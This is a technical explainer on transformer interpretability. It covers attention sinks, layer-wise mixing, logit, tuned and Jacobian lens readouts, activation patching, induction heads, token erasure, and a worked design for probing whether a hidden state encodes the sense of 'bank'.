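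If the sink gets a weight of 0.8 and has a value vector of length 0.05, and all the other values have length 1, the weighted sum can't be longer than 0.8·0.05 + 0.2·1 = 0.24. The head then barely changes the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that does this by default. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, which has the smallest value vector.

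Even when an ordinary word comes first, the large attention weights on it have little to do with the word. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) moved the start token to position 16 and counted the heads that gave a position an average weight above 0.3. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89% of heads still gave that much weight to the first position, which now held an ordinary token, and 43% gave it to the start token at position 16. In Mistral-7B the token mattered more than the position, with 17% of heads above the threshold for the first position and 64% for the start token.

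Kiya and colleagues then removed the start token and forced position 16 to attend only to itself, as the first position in a decoder must. The share of heads that used position 16 as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. They attribute the effect to the absence of mixing, because a position that attends only to itself gets back its own value vector instead of a blend of vectors from several positions. If a prompt starts with "Barack" and has no start token, strong attention to "Barack" from every later word may reflect only that it came first.

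*BOS Summary* (2026) reviews work on models that accept images as well as text, and cites recent evidence that attention sinks encode global information that affects the output. In these models, sinks also form on parts of an image. Those positions can gather information from whatever precedes them, but the first position in a decoder can't contain any information about the text that follows it.

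Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they slow mixing. They derive an upper limit on how much one token can affect another position, which adds up products of attention weights along all paths between them, much like rollout. Weight that goes to the sink is not available for other paths. In Gemma 7B, they changed "greatest" to "best" and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start token. Part of this may be because removing the token makes the model malfunction more generally. In a small model that always saw the start token during training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

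### Mixing by depth in current decoders

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, divide a decoder's layers into three phases, based on models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention is spread widely and positions exchange information. From there to about 85% of the depth, most heads attend to the start token and this exchange largely stops. In the last layers, attention to the start token weakens and attention becomes local.

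The middle phase begins when the vector above the start token becomes extremely long, often 1,000 to 10,000 times its earlier length. To test whether this causes the sinks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the output of the first MLP block at that position in Llama 3 8B. The vector stayed at a normal length, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. The link may be weaker in some models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports ordinary vector lengths at the first position of GPT-2 models without layer normalization, but suggests that some extra attention to that position may remain.

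If mixing does stop for most of the network, hidden states in the middle layers should keep the blend of tokens they acquired early on, apart from what the MLP blocks change. They would then be more stable than the many rounds of attention suggest, though no closer to single words. However, the evidence that mixing stops comes largely from attention weights and has the weakness that Kobayashi and colleagues identified. A head that gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink with a tiny value vector can still move a good deal of information with the remaining 0.2.

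The length of each phase varies too. In some models, the first phase lasts only one layer, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that models such as Llama can also mix strongly in the middle layers. Newer designs may not show the pattern at all. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found all three phases in its baseline model but weaker sinks when it blended in projections from other layers. It also suggests that gated attention reduces the need for a separate middle phase. Kiya and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss as recent architectures designed to reduce sinks.

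### Reading an attention map at early and late layers

In the first layer of a decoder with rotary position embeddings, an attention line from "in" to "Obama" connects those two words, because each state is still the embedding of one token. To measure how much the head copied, one only has to multiply the attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector. The token labels remain a fair approximation for a few more layers. In BERT, a position's own token was always the largest single contributor through layer 3, although by the gradient measure most of each state already came from other tokens.

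Reading attention weights at a middle layer starts with setting aside the attention sink. Plotting software often rescales the remaining weights to fill the colour range, which can make a weight of 0.02 look like a strong link. The lengths of the value vectors show whether such a link matters.

At a late layer, the attention map still shows correctly which positions a head reads from, but the words along its axes only identify those positions. Lys and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B, the states resemble the next token more than the input token from around layer 17 of 26. A query and a key may therefore match because of what the model predicts at those positions. Finding out what the head copies requires an intervention. One could run a model on "Michelle Obama was born in", take the value vector that a late head reads at "Obama", and insert it at the same position in "Barack Obama was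 born in". If the prediction moves from "Hawaii" towards "Chicago", the head read information about the first name from the surname's position, since "Obama" is the same in both prompts.

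## What a layer-by-layer readout shows about a position

*PatchLens* gives an example that uses a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is. At layer 20, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the state above "Tower". Copying that state into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". A logit lens grid would label the column "Tower" and the cell "France", but neither label matches the answer that the copied state produces.

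The grid alone doesn't show whether the model uses "France", whether the state still contains "Tower", or whether the state is about the tower. The lens can return a token the model doesn't use and fail to return one the state still contains, and a state in the tower's column need not be about the tower. Copying the state doesn't settle these questions either. It moves the whole vector at once, so it shows that the state contained enough to change the answer, but not which part changed it.

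### Decoded words that the model does not use

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Zahedi and colleagues studied this and similar questions about American cities, using the 25 that Gemma-3-4B-it answered correctly. The Jacobian lens estimates how a hidden state affects the output at its own and later positions. In the Dallas prompt, it ranked "Texas" among the top five words at "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last word, "is", from layer 23.

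They then replaced "Texas" with "California" in one place at a time. If d(old) and d(new) are the lens's directions for the two words, each of length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h − (h·d(old))·d(old) + 4·|h·d(old)|·d(new).

At "Dallas", this edit changed the answer to "Sacramento". Across 40 such pairs, it produced the new state's capital 92% of the time at layer 21, while random edits never did. At the last word, "is", it succeeded for at most 8% of pairs. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the "Texas" at "Dallas" and doesn't use the "Texas" at "is". The edit at "is" did change the answer, but from "Austin" to "California". Such a late edit in the last column may act directly on the output, so its failure to produce "Sacramento" is weaker evidence than the success at "Dallas".

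They also asked the model to reason step by step. On 92% of the factual questions that the model answered correctly, the Jacobian lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in the question, before any reasoning. It did so for a plausible wrong answer at most 5% of the time. They made no edits in this experiment, so it remains unknown whether the written reasoning depended on that early answer.

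The logit lens can decode a state almost perfectly even when the model can barely use it. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, showed this in small *looped* transformers, which run the same three blocks repeatedly. The models had to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. The researchers took a state that represented the second entity in the chain, inserted it at a later position, and measured how well the model applied the next relation to it. A newly computed state scored 0.650. After further passes through the blocks, the same state scored 0.038, although the logit lens still returned the right entity 96.9% of the time.

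Adding a single direction that distinguishes fresh states from old ones raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031. This shows that whether a readout is correct can be nearly independent of whether the model can use the information. That may be rarer in ordinary language models, since these models have vectors of only 256 numbers and were trained on artificial tasks.

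*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models asked to count letters, such as the "i"s in "distribution". The models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing among one, two and three. Yet linear probes at the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including when the model answered wrongly. The logit lens showed the correct answer weakening in the last layers, and Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the count and then suppress it.

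The probe results also allow a weaker interpretation, in which the hidden state encodes the word's spelling and the probe computes the count. This is plausible because a letter count is a sum over the pieces of a word, and a linear map can easily compute sums. If so, the later layers would have no finished count to suppress.

### Whether the lens and the model use the same directions

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens bases its readouts on information that the model uses. Their method, *causal basis extraction*, looks for the directions in the hidden state that affect the lens most. The influence of a direction v on a function f, such as the lens, is

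σ(v; f) = average of D(f(h) ‖ f(h with v removed)),

where D is the KL divergence. To remove v, they replace the state's component along v with its average over the dataset. Setting a component that is always large to zero could disrupt the later layers in a way that looks like a loss of information.

An optimizer finds the direction that most influences the lens's output, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues removed each of these directions from the model's hidden states, at all positions at once, and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that affected the lens's output more also tended to affect the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but not the model.

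Removing directions that the lens hardly used still changed the model's output, by at least 0.002 bits on average even for the least influential ones. Some of this may be a general effect of disturbing the state, but these directions are also where one would expect to find input tokens that only later positions need. In the four-dimensional model, the tuned lens depends on the two dimensions that encode the prediction, so removing the two that encode "cat" would not affect it. If a later position had to copy "cat", the removal would worsen the model's prediction there. Averaged over a long text, this effect might look small because few positions copy anything.

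Two functions can also depend on the same direction in different ways. Removing it might make the lens favour "Hawaii" and the model "Chicago". Belrose and colleagues therefore measured *stimulus-response alignment* in Pythia 160M. At each layer, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced the state's components along them with those from a random other text, at one position at a time. The change in the lens's output is the stimulus, and the change in the model's final output is the response. For each vocabulary item v, they calculate

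change(v) = log(new probability / old probability) − the average of this over the vocabulary.

The alignment is the cosine between the two lists of changes. Both the average and the cosine weight each token by its probability in the model's original output, so low-probability tokens have little effect.

Suppose there are only three tokens, "Hawaii", "Chicago" and "Kenya". The replacement changes the lens's probabilities from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and the model's from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Both changes shift probability from "Hawaii" to "Chicago", and the alignment is about 0.99. If the model's probabilities had shifted towards "Hawaii" instead, the alignment would be negative.

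In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Together with the correlation of 0.89, this is good evidence that the tuned lens's predictions reflect what the model is computing. But both tests start from directions that affect a prediction of the next token, so neither can show whether the model uses the identity of the input token. To test that, one could extract the directions an input-directed lens relies on and remove them from the model.

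### Missing tokens and copying

When a model uses an input token to predict the next one, it can also make the input token disappear from a readout. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that more than 80% of the neurons that respond to particular tokens write an update that points away from the token that triggered them, while the tokens they promote most are possible next tokens. Such a neuron can fire only if the state encodes the triggering token, and its update makes that token harder to read with the unembedding matrix.

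The primer by Ferrando and colleagues describes other components that may clear information from the residual stream. Some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read from, and some attention heads appear to cancel what they read at their own position. These components could remove the token itself, but lowering a token's output score does not necessarily remove it, because the state may store the token along other directions.

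The clearest evidence that models use retained token identity comes from copying. Elhage and colleagues described *induction heads* in two-layer transformers, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Take the word "waxwing", which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word first appears, a head in an early layer adds to the state above "ax" the information that the preceding token was "w". When "w" appears again, the induction head attends to "ax" because "w" preceded it, and raises the score of "ax" as the next token. The state above "ax" therefore has to supply the identity of both "w", so that the head can find the position, and "ax", so that it can copy the token.

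Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for attention heads that help copy tokens in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens repeated twice, and a corrupted version with the first copy replaced by other tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then inserted one head's output from the intact run into the corrupted run. If this raised the probability of the correct next token, the head was helping to copy it.

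Disabling the strongest of these heads in Llama-2-7b, by replacing their outputs with averages, left the model unable to copy lists of random tokens but still able to translate words. With 32 heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8b, with such heads disabled, rewrote a loop in code as an equivalent one-line expression. These models therefore depend on the identities of individual tokens for exact copying. The heads were spread across the network but were more common in late layers, so some information about token identity must remain usable at earlier positions until those layers. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

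Feucht, Todd and colleagues also found heads that copy whole words. If the tokenizer splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", these heads attend to "ane", the first position where the full word is available. Disabling them harmed translation and the naming of synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying. It remains unclear how far the state above "ane" still supports copying the token "ane" itself. The random sequences don't test this because they contain no multi-token words, and the model could still copy ordinary English words after either set of heads was removed, presumably by using the other set.

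### Erasing token information from a state

Disabling a head shows that the model reads something through it, but leaves the hidden states unchanged. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) instead chose a layer, replaced its hidden states at all positions before the current one with random vectors of the same length, and then ran the remaining layers as usual.

They tested 32-layer models on several tasks. When asked for the capital of a country, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B were as accurate as without the replacement if it happened in roughly the top 30% of the layers. If it happened in much earlier layers, their accuracy was close to chance. By the top layers, the last position apparently already contained the information needed for the answer, so the earlier positions no longer affected it.

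Other tasks depended on the earlier positions through more layers. For sums with single-digit numbers, the random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of the layers of Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics. On SQuAD, where the model has to quote the part of a text that answers a question, Llama2-7B regained its normal accuracy with replacements after layer 25 to 27, but Mistral-7B and Yi-6B never fully did. Quoting requires exact copying, so this longer dependence may be related to the induction heads in late layers, although Llama2-7B's result shows that the task doesn't always require those in the last few layers.

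Replacing a state with a random vector removes its information about context and position along with the token's identity. The test is therefore more informative when it finds no effect, because a model that needs nothing from the state doesn't need the token's identity. If the replacement causes errors, the cause could be the loss of other information.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applies a more selective method to BERT. It removes the directions from which a linear classifier can predict a linguistic property, then runs the later layers on the altered state. Because this removes only information that a linear classifier can find, later layers may still recover the property from what remains.

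Token identity is hard to remove with this method because a linear classifier needs up to k − 1 directions to tell k words apart. Removing the directions for ten words would delete at most nine of the 768 dimensions in BERT-Base, but removing those for its whole vocabulary could delete the entire state. A practical experiment would erase the differences within a small group, such as ten city names, and check whether the model can still copy the right one. Removing nine random directions would serve as a control.

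One can also subtract a single component's output from the residual stream. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) does this in small two-layer models that sort sequences. Once the first MLP block had read the first attention block's output, that output was no longer needed in the residual stream, because the MLP block's own output contained everything relevant to the decision. In some of the models, the first MLP block's output was still needed at the end. The embedding is also a term in the residual stream's sum, so one could subtract it after any layer. If the predictions did not change, the model would no longer depend on the original embedding after that layer, though it might still use a copy of the token that a block had written.

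*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh, 2023) divides the final hidden state into one contribution for each input token, then measures how much the probability of the next word changes when a token's contribution is removed. The most important context words were mainly those that often occur together with the predicted word, followed by words linked to it through grammar or reference. This method shows which input tokens matter for a prediction, but not which intermediate states carried their information.

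### Information from other positions

Even where a model still uses a token, much of the information it reads at that position may come from other positions. For example, an induction head can find the state above "ax" only if that state contains "w". In their earlier work on token erasure, Feucht and colleagues found that when the subject of a factual prompt was a single token, probes at that position identified the preceding token almost every time.

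A column can also contain related facts that don't appear in the text. In the experiment on Gemma-3-4B-it, the Jacobian lens's top word at "Dallas" stayed "Dallas" up to layer 27. But changing "Texas" to "California" in that column produced the new capital in 92% of cases, compared with only 65% for changing "Dallas" to "Oakland". Later positions seem to rely more on the state than on the city when they read from this column, assuming the lens's directions capture both kinds of word equally well.

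Information also moves from one token position to another. In a capital-naming task, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the hidden state above "Russia" with the one above "Japan" from a matching prompt. This changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" when done at layers up to 21, but had no effect from layer 22 onwards. They call this transition the *handoff*, and relate it to a 2023 finding by Geva and colleagues that attention moves facts about a subject to the last position at specific layers.

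In the questions about American cities, the handoff came slightly later. Copying the hidden state above the city's name from another question changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the one above "is" changed it only from layer 25. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz saw a similar switch in Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B when they replaced "Italy" with "France". In the top third of the layers, the models still answered "Rome" after the replacement. A lens may therefore return "Italy" at a layer where the answer no longer depends on it, while the column labelled "is" contains the information that determines the answer.

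Positions with little content of their own seem especially likely to hold information from elsewhere. In the word lists from the Jacobian lens experiments, the states above commas contained a summary of the words so far. Ferrando and colleagues describe something similar in image transformers, where some patches of plain background have unusually long vectors that gather information about the whole image. Labelling such a state "background" would describe little of its content.

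### Checking a claim about one hidden state

If a lens returns "shore" for the layer-20 state at the token "bank", this single readout is weak evidence that the state represents the river sense of the word. A series of tests could support or refute that interpretation.

Testing the claim requires a definition of "represents". A strong definition would require that the state distinguishes the river sense from the financial sense and that later layers use this distinction. In a decoder, the state above "bank" cannot depend on later words, so the evidence for the sense has to come before the word. The state is therefore identical in "She walked to the bank of the river" and "She walked to the bank to open an account". If the claim is based on a sentence like these, the architecture alone is enough to show that it is false.

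A linear probe trained to choose between the two senses of "bank" tests the claim more directly than the tuned lens or the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens is unsuitable because it predicts the next token, which could be "and" for both senses. The Jacobian lens is risky because it often missed words with many senses until about layer 16 or later in Gemma-3-4B-it. Training the probe requires many sentences that end in "bank", half for each sense. If the probe scores about 50% on new sentences, the claim fails, at least for a sense that is linearly encoded. With 200 test sentences, scores up to about 57% are within two standard errors of chance, so 55% would not support the claim.

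A high score could still reflect the topic of the sentence instead of the sense of the word. The test set should therefore include sentences in which the two disagree:

| Sentence | Topic of the other words | Sense of "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| They moored the boat and climbed onto the bank | water | river |
| She collected her wages and took them to the bank | money | financial |
| The accountants dropped their ledgers and swam to the bank | money | river |
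| The sailors left their boats and applied for jobs at the bank | water | financial |

If the probe labels the third sentence "financial" and the fourth "river", it has detected the topic, and its result doesn't support the claim. Another control is to train a second probe on the state above the word just before "bank". If the second probe does equally well, the information is general context that was available before the model reached "bank".

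The experiment also needs a control for position, in case one sense of "bank" tends to appear in longer sentences. This control retrains the probe with labels shuffled among sentences that have "bank" at the same position. If the retrained probe scores as well as the original, position explains the result.

The probe may also have memorized individual clues such as "moored" and "wages". Datta and colleagues avoided this problem in their letter-counting experiment by never using the same word in both training and test data. Here, the two sets would need different clue words. If the score then falls to chance, the probe has learned a list of clues rather than a general difference between the senses.

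Running the probe at every layer shows whether layer 20 is special. In a model with rotary position embeddings, the vector above "bank" is the same in every sentence before the first layer, so the score there has to be 50%. A higher score points to a mistake in the experiment. The score should then rise as attention brings in the earlier words. If it has fallen back to chance by layer 20, the claim is wrong about that layer. If it stays at 95% from layer 8 to the end, the claim may be true, but it applies just as well to most of the column.

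None of these tests shows that the model uses the sense. To test that, one can follow each sentence with a question, such as whether the bank is land or a business, and replace the layer-20 state above "bank" in a river sentence with the state from a financial sentence that has "bank" at the same position. If the answer changes from "land" to "business", the model used information in that state. If the replacement works at layer 12 but not at layer 20, later positions had already received the sense, and the claim that the model uses it at layer 20 is false however well the probe performs. If the replacement doesn't work at any layer, the model probably gets the answer directly from words such as "moored".

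Replacing the whole state also transfers other information from the financial sentence. A narrower edit changes only the direction w that the probe relies on:

h′ = h + (m − w·h)·w,

where w has length 1 and m is the average of w·h over the financial sentences. If this changes the answer while an equally large change in a random direction does not, the model uses the distinction that the probe found. If only the replacement of the whole state works, the state may still represent the sense, but not in the form that the probe detected.
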